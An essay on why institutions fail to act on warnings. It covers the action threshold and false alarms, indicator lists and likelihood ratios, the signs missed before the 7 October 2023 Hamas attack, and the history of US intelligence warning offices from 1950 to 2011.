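# Institutional remedies for the gap between warning and action

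## Why warnings fail to produce action, and what a remedy has to change

A warning is a message that a specific harm may come, addressed to someone who could act on it in time. Governments, armies and companies have often received warnings and done little before the harm arrived. Conflict researchers use the term "warning-response gap" for the failure to take timely protective action despite a usable warning. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) traces the idea to a 1997 report on preventive diplomacy by Alexander George and Jane Holl.

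Institutions have tried to close the gap with devices such as lists of signs for analysts to watch, offices whose main job is to warn, people assigned to argue the other side, evacuation triggers, legal duties to answer a warning, registers of national risks, and inquiries after a disaster. Governments and AI developers have begun to build similar channels and thresholds for the risks of AI. Whether a device helps depends a good deal on where the warning would otherwise have failed.

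### From detection to execution

A warning passes through six steps. Somebody detects a sign of the harm, and somebody assesses what it means. The assessment then has to reach a person with authority, who must believe it, decide what to do, and get others to carry out the decision. A failure at any step looks much the same from outside, as a disaster that somebody foresaw, but the remedies differ widely. For example, more sensors will not help if a minister has the right report but doubts it.

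*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, defines warning to include the later steps. To warn is to communicate explicitly and persuasively with people who have the authority and responsibility to act, so a worried analyst who tells nobody has not warned.

Delay between warning and action can leave too little time to respond. Strategic warning is notice that a threat is developing, given early enough to change plans, while tactical warning is notice that the threat is about to strike. Proctor would drop both terms because writers use them in contradictory ways, but the difference in time would remain. Past some point, a true warning loses value with every hour because defences take time to mobilise. Ikani's example is the last message about a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which arrived on the morning of 7 December 1941, when effective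 military action may no longer have been feasible.

The Russian hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, shows how a warning can fail in the middle of the chain. According to Ikani, Dutch intelligence had penetrated the hackers' network and alerted the Americans in 2015. An FBI agent then called the DNC's switchboard, and the operator transferred him to a general help desk. The employee he eventually reached doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote an unalarming memo. The DNC did not cooperate fully until June 2016, nine months after the first call. WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails the next month.

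Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the failure came at a later stage. US agencies told the White House that Russia could invade that February and that Vladimir Putin would decide at the last minute. The Biden administration accepted this, but the French and German governments did not. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave overland. Ikani attributes much of the allies' disbelief to earlier American errors, above all over Iraq two decades before, and to the US government's surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021.

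In Washington, too, believing the warnings was not enough to prompt the strongest measures before the invasion. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer points out in an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that governments imposed the most consequential sanctions and substantially increased lethal aid to Kyiv only after Russian forces had crossed the border. US intelligence reports also wrongly predicted that Kyiv would fall in a week or two at most, according to current and former officials who spoke to The Intercept (2022). That error may have weakened the response, because sending weapons to defend a capital seems less worthwhile if it is expected to fall soon.

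Ikani still counts the American performance as a warning success because leaders received the message in time, understood it and took it seriously. The Cipher Brief's contributor treats the same months as a clear case of institutions failing to act. They differ mainly over whether the process ends when leaders take a warning seriously or when institutions act on it. If closing the gap requires protective action, the warning succeeded but part of the gap remained.

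### The action threshold and its false alarms

Waiting is sometimes the right response to a warning, because protective action costs something too. Let C be the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avert if the harm comes. (L is not the whole damage. Whatever the action cannot save does not count.) Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who waits loses L with probability p, which is p × L on average. Acting is the cheaper course when p × L > C, or

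p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. The rule simplifies the decision by treating a certain loss of 10 as equal to a one-in-twenty chance of losing 200, and by assuming that p is reliable and that the choice is now or never. If a day's delay would bring better information and still leave time to act, the delay itself has value.

If acting costs C = 10 and prevents a loss of L = 200, the threshold for acting is a 10/200, or 5%, chance of disaster. Someone who acts at or just above that threshold is right to do so, but about 19 of every 20 actions will be false alarms. A false alarm is a warning or protective action that the feared event does not follow, though acting may well have been the right decision. At exactly 5%, 20 actions cost 200 and the one followed by a disaster saves 200, so the savings equal the cost. At 10%, each action gains 10 on average, although nine in ten are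 still false alarms.

Those are averages, and one warner's record can differ from them. If each alarm has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that 20 independent alarms all turn out false is 0.95 to the twentieth power, about 36%. An office that raises one such alarm a year has a 60% chance of going ten years without being right once, so its head could do the job perfectly for a decade and still leave with a reputation for alarmism.

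Career incentives also discourage whoever has to decide from acting. An official who acts on a warning that comes to nothing is blamed visibly and personally, as The Cipher Brief's contributor argues, whereas predecessors, colleagues and the institution share the blame for a failure to act. To illustrate with the threshold formula, suppose that an official feels the whole of the 10 but only a fifth of the 200. The official's private threshold is then 10/40, or 25%. For any warning between 5% and 25%, the public would want action but a sensible official would wait. Better analysis would not close the gap between the two thresholds.

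Some planners require even more certainty. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2025) describes military plans that depend on unambiguous warning, meaning knowledge of what will happen, when and how, which amounts to a threshold close to 100%. Copple notes that the final confirmation is normally the attack itself, because attackers have every reason to deceive.

Warnings can also fail because of the cry-wolf problem, in which each false alarm lowers belief in the next warning. A leader who has learned to halve whatever the warning office reports will treat a warning of 8% as 4%, which is below the threshold in the example. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, lost his standing against the intelligence officers this way after a false alarm in May 1973, five months before the real attack. Ikani finds something similar before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The Polish and Swedish foreign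 ministers, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, repeatedly warned their EU colleagues, many of whom dismissed them as "Russia hawks". Several of the unpersuaded countries also had energy ties with Russia, so it's hard to say how much fatigue and how much self-interest led them to discount the warnings. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* recorded that critics of the public American warnings in 2022 invoked the boy who cried wolf. Some of the dates that officials floated did pass without an attack before the invasion came.

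Listeners are right to discount some warnings. If a warner's predictions come true one time in 20, listeners should discount them if the warner put the chance at 50%, but not if the warner put it at 5%, which was accurate. Listeners can tell these cases apart only if warnings include probabilities and someone records how often they come true. The advice to warners conflicts here, because Proctor wants them to persuade, while Ikani observes that analysts who set out to persuade may simplify their findings.

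### Whether organisation can improve the odds

The political scientist Richard Betts, the best-known sceptic, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) that organisational reform cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement wavers, and the reforms that follow one failure atrophy. He attributed the major failures more to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, than to analysts failing to find the data. He considered the usual proposals, including worst-case analysis, devil's advocacy, merging agencies, and rewards and penalties for analysts. He judged them either impractical, because leaders have so little time, or likely to create new problems while solving old ones. Even as a junior staff member of the National Security Council, he had never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his own work.

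The claim about new problems matters most for remedies. Worst-case analysis catches more real threats by raising more alarms, but the extra false alarms make people less likely to believe later ones. Giving rival advocates equal weight strengthens mistaken arguments along with sound ones, and leaves a leader who isn't an expert to judge between experts. Betts also cites two failures where a rule written to prevent either one would have made the other more likely. A US Senate committee blamed the Cyprus failure of 1974 partly on leaders who preferred raw reports to finished analysis, while in the Middle East in 1973, finished analysis had led people to disregard the raw signs.

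Decades later he found the same pattern in fusion centres, units that pool analysts from several agencies. According to the CIA's review of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*, the drawbacks he saw were less competition between analyses, new barriers to the flow of information, and large, entrenched bureaucracies.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals are always somewhere in the pipeline before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. He says much of the field is trying to use those signals to avoid failures. Proctor, who is part of that effort, thinks agencies lack a theory of warning and would do better if they managed it as a distinct mission, with people who look for new threats, people who track known ones, and people who make sure the warning reaches someone with power. The Cipher Brief's contributor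 wants a named owner for the step between warning and decision, rehearsals for the leaders who will receive warnings, and protection for subordinates who act prudently on a warning when the threat doesn't materialize.

As evidence that the gap is avoidable, the contributor cites his own corporate intelligence team. It correctly predicted the 24-hour period in which the 2022 war would start, and its employer moved people out beforehand. This is a single success, reported by the head of the team. The company also faced a much easier choice than any government. Moving some staff costs little compared with losing them, so its C/L was low, whereas early sanctions would have hurt the economies that imposed them. Copple's remedy is to change how planners and leaders think. This costs no money, but she concedes that beliefs in the defence establishment are very hard to dislodge. Her remedy also resembles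 what Betts called cognitive rehabilitation, which he listed among disappointing solutions.

The two camps contradict each other less than it seems, because some failures can be inevitable without their number being fixed. Betts's argument is strong against anyone who promises an end to surprise, but weaker against someone who hopes to cut missed warnings from five to four with a tolerable increase in false alarms. In practice, the camps disagree about whether a reform's gains exceed the new faults it brings, and whether those gains last. These are empirical questions, and the evidence on them is limited.

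### Why the record is hard to read

Ikani's typology is the most careful recent attempt to grade warnings. She scores each case on three dimensions: analytical (whether the threat was understood accurately and early), process (whether the warning reached the right people) and political (whether they took it seriously and considered action). Each gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure. She applied the scheme to three cases, using 23 public records.

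| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK before COVID-19 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| US and Russian interference in the 2016 election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU before the annexation of Crimea | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The grades separate cases that the word "failure" would lump together. A better channel might have helped the Americans in 2016, but it would have done little for the EU in 2014, where the message arrived and the listeners rejected it. Still, the grades are one scholar's reading, and she uses the cases to illustrate them, not to test them. The harm also occurred in all three cases. The scheme can show where a warning broke down, but it doesn't cover warnings that were heeded and turned out to be wrong.

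That omission is common, partly because successes are hard to see. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because surprise is lost, the prediction turns out to be false, which Betts notes would discredit the analysis. Agencies also tend to keep their successes classified.

Hindsight also distorts the record. After a disaster, investigators search the files and find the warning that preceded it, but nobody looks through the files of quiet years for warnings that proved false. Suppose an office sent 100 equally confident warnings and five came true. Five inquiries would each correctly find that leaders had ignored a clear warning, but a leader reading all 100 as they arrived could not have known which five would come true. Judging a remedy requires knowing about the other 95 and what acting on them would have required, and few studies count them.

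A simple accuracy score won't work either. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. His accuracy score would be over 95%, even though he missed both world wars.

Given records of this kind, one can at least ask of each remedy what it changes in the chain and in the sum of costs. Four questions cover most of it:

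- **Who must listen?** A device that produces a better warning for nobody in particular stops at the third step.
- **By when?** The answer has to leave enough time to carry the action out, and without a deadline a leader can always wait for a clearer sign.
- **With what power?** The listener may be able to order action, or only to advise someone else who can.
- **At what cost if the alarm is false?** This covers the cost of the action itself, which sets the threshold, and also the price that the person who warned or acted pays for the 19 alarms in 20 that come to nothing.

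## Lists of indicators: how analysts watch for an attack

Before an army invades, it must stock ammunition, alert its units or move them forward, and issue an order to attack. Analysts can list these steps in advance and watch for signs of them. Each entry on the list is an indicator, an observable event that is more likely if someone is preparing an attack than if nobody is. The list helps analysts detect and assess a threat, but it doesn't by itself put their conclusion before anyone with the power to act.

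### Building a list

Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, which the CIA kept secret until 1995, explained how American analysts used the method against the Soviet Union. Analysts start by imagining the attack. Patton wanted them to assume that the Soviets were looking for a good moment to strike, would try for surprise, perhaps during a calm period, and might attack with forces the Americans thought inadequate. He meant these as working hypotheses and accepted that any of them could be wrong in a particular case.

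Analysts then list the steps the adversary would have to take. They can draw on what any army must do, on the adversary's own doctrine, and on what it did in a recent crisis. Analysts learn the most from real crises, but these are rare. After the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, Western analysts revised their lists using what they had learned about Soviet mobilisation. The entries need to be specific, so "mobilisation" may become a dozen separate items.

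Next, analysts have to translate each step into something a person or sensor could notice. Patton reserved "indicator" for the action itself and used "indication" for evidence that the adversary was taking it. Late civil-defence preparations, for example, would be an indicator. Embassy staff in Moscow might see indications of them, such as closed subway stations and fire engines missing from their usual places.

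Indicator lists also need people to watch for the items on them. Patton's colleagues planned separate lists for radio monitors, embassy staff and rail passengers, who could report what they saw from the train window. Other lists would name units where any activity would matter, such as an air transport unit suspected of ferrying nuclear weapons. When a pattern began to form, analysts would tell collectors in the field which missing indicators to look for.

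The results help set the level of alert. Patton described a progression from a general sense of unease to a conditional warning that certain further steps could mean war was imminent, and then to an unconditional warning that an attack was coming. The US Defense Department's current warning system has formal alert postures called Watch Conditions.

Finally, analysts have to keep revising the list. Patton admitted that his colleagues had no satisfactory list for missiles, because they still had too little experience with their own.

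He also sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range preparations to actions immediately before an attack. Most later lists dropped the stages because real preparations didn't follow them. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May. Before suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956, the Soviets compressed their preparations into a few days.

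### From check lists to a warning network

Indicator lists seem to date from 1948. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter in a history of Canadian, American and British warning arrangements, describes a British checklist for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany. British analysts passed it to the Americans after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia. American officials apparently expanded it to 112 indicators, and Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee cut it to 81.

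In late 1949 the US agencies' joint committee asked each member to name two "Check List officers" to follow the evidence on each indicator and meet regularly. Within months the Army judged this inadequate. The director of central intelligence, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, thought the name "Check List Group" suggested mere filing, and in 1950 a Watch Committee took over the work.

Officials worried from the start that analysts would use the lists mechanically. The State Department shared this fear, though it conceded that lists made watching more systematic. A senior CIA official admired the Air Force's wall-mounted indications board but called it "incipiently dangerous" if used alone, and he trusted well-trained people more. Others later proposed a machine that would store coded, weighted reports and return a "temperature", along with the likely place and time of the danger. Patton was reluctant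 because the reports were uncertain and the weights even more so, but he didn't want to rule the idea out forever.

According to a 1954 US estimate, the warning system could be expected to give between 30 days and six months of warning if the Soviets mobilised before a full-scale attack. By 1957, according to the same estimate, there might be only a few hours of warning, or no specific warning beyond radar.

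Cynthia Grabo, a US warning analyst, wrote the most comprehensive manual of the method, *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, in the 1960s and early 1970s. She thought analysts might learn more from compiling a list than from having one, because compiling it forced them to work out how an adversary would go to war. Collectors tended to leave their copies in the safe. Grabo insisted that ticking off items had never produced a warning and never would. She preferred a chronology that recorded each unusual event under the date it happened, regardless of when the report came in, so that analysts might see that seemingly unrelated events had begun at the same time.

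*The Defense Warning Network* (Department of Defense, 2013), a directive amended in 2020, governs the present American military warning system. According to Proctor, the network's handbook has analysts write a baseline or "statement of normalcy" when they develop indicators, so that they can recognise a departure from it. According to DVIDS's *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic Warning Mission*, the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted a common template so that it, the Joint Staff and the regional commands would all watch a similar set of indicators.

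### What makes an indicator good

Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), training slides from a firm that teaches analytic methods, lists five qualities of a good indicator: observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Analysts commonly add a sixth, timeliness. Proactive Worldwide (2019), a consultancy, ranks indicators by how long before the event they become visible, and puts those that give less than a week's notice at the bottom. The examples below imagine an army preparing to invade a neighbour.

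| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | The sign appears early enough for someone to respond | Field hospitals move forward three weeks before the attack; artillery fire is too late |
| Observable | Someone can realistically see and report it | Satellites can photograph tanks on trains, but not a ruler's private decision |
| Valid | It measures preparation and not something else | Ammunition reaching forward depots bears on readiness; angry editorials may only show the public mood |
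| Reliable | Different observers would record the same thing | "More than 50 aircraft away from their home bases", in place of "abnormal air activity" |
| Stable | Its meaning holds over time, so that analysts can compare one period with another | The monthly number of reservists on duty, counted the same way each year |
| Unique | Together with the other signs, it points to the feared event alone | Evacuating border villages while calling up reservists; an annual exercise explains neither |

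Few indicators meet all six criteria, and timeliness often conflicts with uniqueness. A country may build up its fuel stocks months before a war, but it may also do so because fuel is cheap. An order to attack has only one meaning, but it comes when little time is left.

### Why counting signs misleads

Some analysts track a list by counting how many indicators have appeared, but some indicators are more informative than others. Pherson Associates recommends a matrix with possible futures across the top and indicators down the side. Analysts rate how likely each indicator is in each future, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely", and discard those that would appear in nearly every future.

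A likelihood ratio measures how well a sign distinguishes preparations for an attack from ordinary activity. It is the probability of seeing the sign if an attack is in preparation, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is. A sign that appears in 50% of preparations and 10% of ordinary periods has a ratio of 5. A sign with a ratio of 1 gives no information about whether an attack is in preparation.

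To combine signs, analysts convert the starting probability into odds and multiply by each ratio. Suppose the chance that a neighbour is preparing an attack is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Three signs then appear:

- The army cancels all leave (ratio 5).
- It calls up reservists (ratio 4).
- Buses disappear from the depots of a large city (ratio 3).

If the signs are independent, meaning that none makes another more likely once we know whether an attack is in preparation, the ratios multiply to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. The odds become 60 to 99, a probability of 60/159, or about 38%.

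But suppose the army took the buses to carry the reservists. The missing buses then add no evidence beyond the call-up, so we leave out their ratio. The odds are 20 to 99, which gives a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. A board would show three lights in both cases, but an official who acts only above 25% should wait in this case and act in the earlier one. If the missing buses are partly a separate sign, the probability lies between the two.

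Many weak signs together can still be little evidence of an attack. Ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, raise the probability of an attack from 1% to only about 2.6%, whereas a single sign with a ratio of 10 raises it to about 9%.

A count of lit indicators also leaves out the signs that fail to appear. A missing sign makes an attack less likely, but only to the extent that analysts would have seen the sign if it had been there. In the earlier example, the cancelled leave and the call-up together gave a 17% probability of attack. If an army preparing to attack would move its field hospitals forward nine times in ten, against three in ten otherwise, then knowing that the hospitals haven't moved lowers the probability to about 3%. If analysts would notice only half of all such moves, seeing none lowers it only to about 12%.

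The arithmetic is simple, but the ratios are hard to get. Wars are rare and differ from one another, so analysts have to estimate most ratios by judgement. If each ratio in the three-sign example were half as large, the result would be 7% instead of 38%. Still, the method makes analysts ask how often a sign appears when nothing is wrong and whether two signs are really one, which they don't have to do when they only count signs.

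### How lists fail

Exercises are hard to interpret because they involve much of what an attack does, including moving troops, testing communications and bringing up supplies. If an army would certainly hold its autumn exercise before an attack, but also holds one in four out of five ordinary years, the ratio is 1.25, and a 1% chance of attack rises to only about 1.2%. An attacker can therefore disguise its preparations as an exercise. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an article on warning analysis hosted by the CIA, describes an imaginary country called Great Frusinia exercising near a neighbour's border. A military analyst counts the units taking part, while an indications analyst asks whether the threat to the neighbour could disguise a surprise attack on the United States. Patton's answer was to treat every exercise as a deployment or a possible rehearsal. That reduces the chance of missing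 an attack, but it means treating many ordinary exercises as suspicious.

Deliberate deception is harder to deal with, since the adversary can learn what the watchers look for and either hide it or stage it. In 1962 the Soviet Union moved thousands of combat troops, missiles and tanks towards Cuba without noticeable signs at home, and Western watchers noticed something unusual only because the force went by sea. East Germany also surprised the West when it closed the border inside Berlin on 13 August 1961, although Western intelligence then considered its coverage there better than anywhere else in the communist world. Analysts had studied the signs carefully, but these pointed to a milder step, closing the border between Berlin and the surrounding East German territory.

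Analysts can miss a slow build-up if they compare each report only with the last. A force that grows by 5% a week more than triples in half a year, but no single week shows a dramatic change. Comparing each report with a fixed baseline, as the Defense Warning Network's handbook recommends, makes the growth visible. The baseline has to stay fixed, because an analyst who updates it every month will soon treat the build-up as normal.

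Lists also tend to describe the last war. Studying how China entered the Korean War in 1950 was valuable, but that history became a less certain guide as Chinese forces and procedures changed. *Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning*, from INSA, a US association of intelligence professionals and contractors, argues that the established definition of indications and warning doesn't address the particular challenges of cyber threats. A cyber intruder doesn't need to move troops, so analysts watching only for troop trains would miss the intrusion.

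Some threats, such as a famine or a run on a currency, do not depend on an adversary's decision. Patton defined an indicator as an action the Soviets had to take before they were ready for war, but nobody has to take a set of steps to bring about these events. The Defense Warning Network's mission still includes political and economic instability and failing states (Federation of American Scientists, 2013), and analysts can list conditions that make such events more likely. Pherson Associates, for example, charts quarterly ratings of riots, inflation, capital flight, coup rumours and other signs of instability for a country it calls Zambria. However, countries can live with most of these for years, so the ratios will usually be low and the timing vague.

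### The night of 6 to 7 October 2023

Several of these weaknesses appeared together in Israel in the hours before Hamas attacked from Gaza. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that an Israeli army inquiry found Military Intelligence and the Southern Command had received at least five warning signs that evening and night. These included the activation of dozens of SIM cards in mobile phones in Gaza and suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket deployment. The article describes the others only as unclear indicators.

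Officials found a plausible innocent explanation for each sign, mostly that similar things had happened in the preceding weeks, months and years. They also had reason to think the activity might be defensive, because leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting the week before had suggested that Israel was considering killing senior Hamas figures in Gaza. One of Patton's key questions had been how analysts could tell such precautions from preparations for a deliberate attack.

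Hamas had organised violent riots along the border on Fridays throughout the summer, but Friday 6 October was so quiet that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in the daily report. Commanders were relieved. The quiet was also a departure from the weekly pattern, although it would have been weak evidence by itself because a quiet Friday has many possible causes.

The likelihood ratio helps explain why more signs didn't produce more alarm. An official who completely explains away each sign gives it a ratio of 1, so no number of signs raises the estimated chance of an attack. If each of the five signs had a modest ratio of 2 instead, and they were independent, together they would have raised a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack to about 3%. The signs probably weren't independent, since fear of assassination could account for several at once, so the true figure may have been lower,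 but even a small probability can justify a minor precaution.

The precaution would have seemed risky to the people deciding. Hamas watched Israeli movements, and intelligence officers feared that a visible alert would reveal how they had detected Hamas's covert activity. They therefore kept the signs from soldiers and commanders near the border. The need to protect the source raised the action threshold. The inquiry concluded that the army could have improved its readiness without compromising its sources.

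No one had all the information either. Senior officers in Military Intelligence and Southern Command received only part of it, as did the air force officers whom the army asked to prepare two drones. The air force commander received no briefing. The head of Military Intelligence knew of the signs but took no part in the night's assessment. No one prepared a structured intelligence assessment or declared the situation urgent. Southern Command planned to increase aerial surveillance the next day.

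The signs never triggered even the lowest level of intelligence alert. After a joint assessment during the night, the chief of staff and the head of Southern Command decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division. Of these soldiers, 157 died in the fighting on 7 October. According to the inquiry, an alert would probably have followed if a single authority had seen everything. That is plausible, but the investigators knew how the night ended. In Ynetnews's account of the inquiry, the alert depended throughout on officers judging that the signs meant an attack. Ynetnews mentions no rule that required anyone to take a stated step in response to a particular sign or number of signs.

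### How far anyone has tested the method

In her *Handbook*, Grabo claimed a "demonstrably good record" for the indications method in several crises and complained that almost no one believed in it anyway. Her evidence was experience with real crises, which has some value, particularly where analysts recorded their judgements at the time. But like most records of warning, it leaves out the years without a crisis.

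The matrix that Pherson Associates recommends is a useful check on the list because it removes signs that would appear in any scenario. But it doesn't test whether the remaining signs predict anything. Analysts base the ratings on their own expectations, so if they are wrong about how an enemy would attack, their ratings will be wrong too.

A proper test would give one group of analysts an indicator list and another group the same reports without it. The reports would come from quiet periods as well as from the months before real attacks, with names and dates disguised. Researchers could then compare missed attacks, false alarms and days of warning gained. They could also estimate a rough likelihood ratio for each sign from how often it appeared in each kind of period. Published trials of this sort are hard to find, and secrecy is only part of the reason. Proctor quotes a scholar who found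 that the research literature has no shared understanding of what warning is or how best to measure its success. Ikani's graded outcomes would help with the scoring, because a list that leads analysts to the right week but the wrong target has partly succeeded.

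## Dedicated warning offices in US intelligence and their abolition

On the night before the Hamas attack, several Israeli headquarters each had some of the signs, but nobody put them together. Governments set up warning offices partly to prevent this. These are standing units whose only or main task is to warn, separate from the units that report daily events. US intelligence had one, in changing forms, from 1950 until 2011.

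*Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the design changed, based mostly on declassified memos. Marchio spent years grading intelligence analysis for the US government.

| Design | Staff | Products | Route to the president | Why officials replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch Committee, 1950–1975 | Agency representatives, served by the National Indications Center | A regular warning report | Indirect, through the report | Bland wording, and a surprise war in 1973 |
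| Strategic Warning Staff, 1975–1982 | Ten analysts on paper | Warning notices, a monthly report, a weekly alert list | Through the intelligence director, or direct in an emergency | Failure over Iran, and pressure from Congress for one senior officer |
| National Intelligence Officer for Warning, 1979–2011 | One senior officer, with a small staff from 1982 | Alert Memoranda | Through the intelligence director | A shrinking role after 2001; nothing equivalent followed |

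### The Watch Committee and its bland reports

The Watch Committee replaced the checklist officers and belonged to the US Intelligence Board, where the agency heads met. The committee's members agreed on a warning report, and the National Indications Center kept watch for them. By the early 1970s, critics inside the government were calling both bodies isolated and obsolete. A 1972 study for the Defense Department urged drastic restructuring.

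One complaint was that the reports were bland. A CIA paper attributed this to the compromise language that the members needed to cover major differences between their agencies. Suppose one agency puts the chance of an attack at 30% and another puts it at 3%. Both can agree to a sentence saying that an attack is possible but not expected soon. An official who should act if the chance is above 10% needs to know that the agencies disagree, but can't tell that from the sentence.

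The committee also issued few strategic warnings. William Colby, who became director of central intelligence (head of the CIA and the wider intelligence community) in September 1973, explained that its charter was so narrow that it had had little occasion to issue them in 20 years. He also complained that it concentrated on small problems and neglected major ones. The two faults may be connected, since a committee that reports regularly on the threat of attack will tend to fill its reports with other subjects when no attack is coming.

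### Kissinger's complaints and the Alert Memorandum

Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Colby in June 1973 that warning was more a political problem than a military one. The agencies then failed to warn of the Yom Kippur War that October and of India's nuclear test in May 1974. A review of the Indian case concluded that the United States had lost the chance to try diplomacy before the test because of the failure.

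At a meeting in August 1974, Kissinger complained that after every crisis officials could go back and read intelligence that had been available but too often hadn't reached him or the president. The failure he described occurred between detection and execution.

Colby's staff concluded from this that senior officials have had no warning unless somebody tells them they are being warned. Colby noted that after a crisis the agencies could usually show they had forecast it, but they had generally accepted no responsibility for warning anyone. The daily intelligence bulletin might cover 15 or 20 situations, so a line about the one that mattered could protect an agency at the next inquiry without alerting a busy reader.

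Colby's answer was the Alert Memorandum, a separate paper about one situation, explicitly labeled as a warning. Any agency head on the Intelligence Board could propose one, as could senior officials in intelligence or foreign affairs. A National Intelligence Officer, a senior officer who covered one region or subject for the whole intelligence community, normally drafted it. The director then issued it to the Washington Special Actions Group, the crisis committee that the national security adviser chaired.

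An Alert Memorandum could warn of an event without judging it likely. In February 1975, for example, one dealt with the Israel-Lebanon border. Colby told Kissinger that serious fighting there between Israel and Palestinian guerrillas could upset the diplomacy over the Golan Heights. Such a warning suits an official who will act even when the probability is low.

The device specified who should receive a warning and made the warning hard to overlook. But the procedure, as Marchio describes it, did not require the readers to reply or to decide anything by a set date.

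### Ten analysts in the Pentagon

Colby and his colleagues distinguished "big-W" warning, of military attack by a major communist power, from "small-w" warning, of lesser wars and political crises. Small-w warnings went into Alert Memoranda. Colby gave big-W warning to the new Strategic Warning Staff, which replaced the Watch Committee and the National Indications Center on 3 March 1975.

Officials spent months arguing over which attacks the staff should have to warn of. William Hyland of the State Department pointed out that a mandate to warn of attacks on the United States and its allies might leave out a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia, which was not an ally. The final directive instead listed the possible attackers: the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China and North Korea. The staff had to warn if any of them was considering military action beyond its borders, or was already using its forces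 abroad in ways that might lead to a confrontation with the United States.

The agencies also argued over who would control the warning staff. Daniel Graham, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), wanted his agency to take charge of strategic warning, but the State Department and the National Security Agency distrusted that idea. Under a compromise, the staff sat in the Pentagon and relied on the DIA for computers and communications, but it worked for the director of central intelligence. A DIA general, Lincoln Faurer, headed the operation, and a CIA officer ran the staff as his deputy.

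CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), a memo written three days after the staff began work, describes a plan for ten analysts, two each from the CIA, the DIA and the National Security Agency, and one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and State Department. When warranted, the staff would issue a strategic warning notice to the director, who would tell the president and the National Security Council or take other action. If time was short, Faurer could send the notice straight to the president and the council, with copies to the director and the agency heads.

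Under the new rules for writing reports, the staff would ask the agencies for contributions but could publish its own interpretation, and it would record any major disagreement. According to the CIA memo, this would avoid the "least common denominator approach" of the past. In the earlier example, the staff could print both the 30% and the 3%, and say which it thought was closer to the truth.

The staff was smaller than planned. In October 1975 it still had no analysts from the State Department, the Army or the Navy, which suggests that the agencies gave it a low priority. It had no occasion to issue a warning notice in its first two months. It produced monthly reports, one of which used Bayesian charts to assess a possible North Korean attack, an early use of the odds calculation described in the section on indicators. It also sent a weekly alert list to the people collecting intelligence.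 Some agencies wanted daily notes too, but Colby's deputy advised him to discourage these because they would take up too much of the staff's time.

In June 1976, a CIA research manager argued that the staff was not equipped to give strategic warning and that the job belonged to the entire intelligence community. Three colleagues, including the staff's former director, replied that there had to be one place where people looked only at warning indicators and had no duty to produce current intelligence. Officials repeated both arguments over the next 50 years.

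The system soon lost its sponsors when Colby, his deputy and Faurer all left. Three directors of central intelligence served in quick succession, and congressional investigations preoccupied the agencies. The community issued no Alert Memoranda between August 1976 and late 1978. During that gap, in the autumn of 1977, unrest broke out in Iran, and it drove the shah from the country in early 1979. For most of the crisis, leaders had no Alert Memorandum to act on.

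### One officer responsible for warning

The House intelligence committee reported in August 1978 that awareness of warning was low among both intelligence officers and the people they served. The committee wanted a senior official to take charge of warning. In May 1979 a revised directive created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who took over both big-W and small-w warning. The directive defined warning broadly enough to include any event of major importance to US security.

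The same directive made every organisation and person in the community responsible for spotting developments that called for a warning. It therefore included both positions in the later dispute, that one officer should be in charge of warning and that everyone should be responsible for it.

An internal paper in 1981 set out six options for the Strategic Warning Staff, from enlarging it to closing it. The paper recommended replacing it with six professionals at CIA headquarters, who would support the warning officer by publishing alternative explanations of emerging crises, as well as longer research papers. The National Warning Staff, a group similar to the one proposed, replaced it in October 1982.

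That design lasted until 2011, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, abolished both the post and its staff. Marchio says their role had already shrunk in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorism dominated intelligence work. Clapper was also reorganising the intelligence community around managers for every region and subject. *Change and Continuity*, an article on the CIA's website, describes each manager as accountable for the community's whole effort in one area. A warning officer's work would have cut across all of those areas, so Clapper may have thought the post redundant, but this is an inference.

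### What the counts of alerts show

The intelligence community sent 15 Alert Memoranda in the first year and another 23 between November 1978 and the winter of 1981. The intelligence scholar Philip Davies, whom Marchio cites, credits the system after 1979 with accurate memoranda on the crisis in Poland, the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

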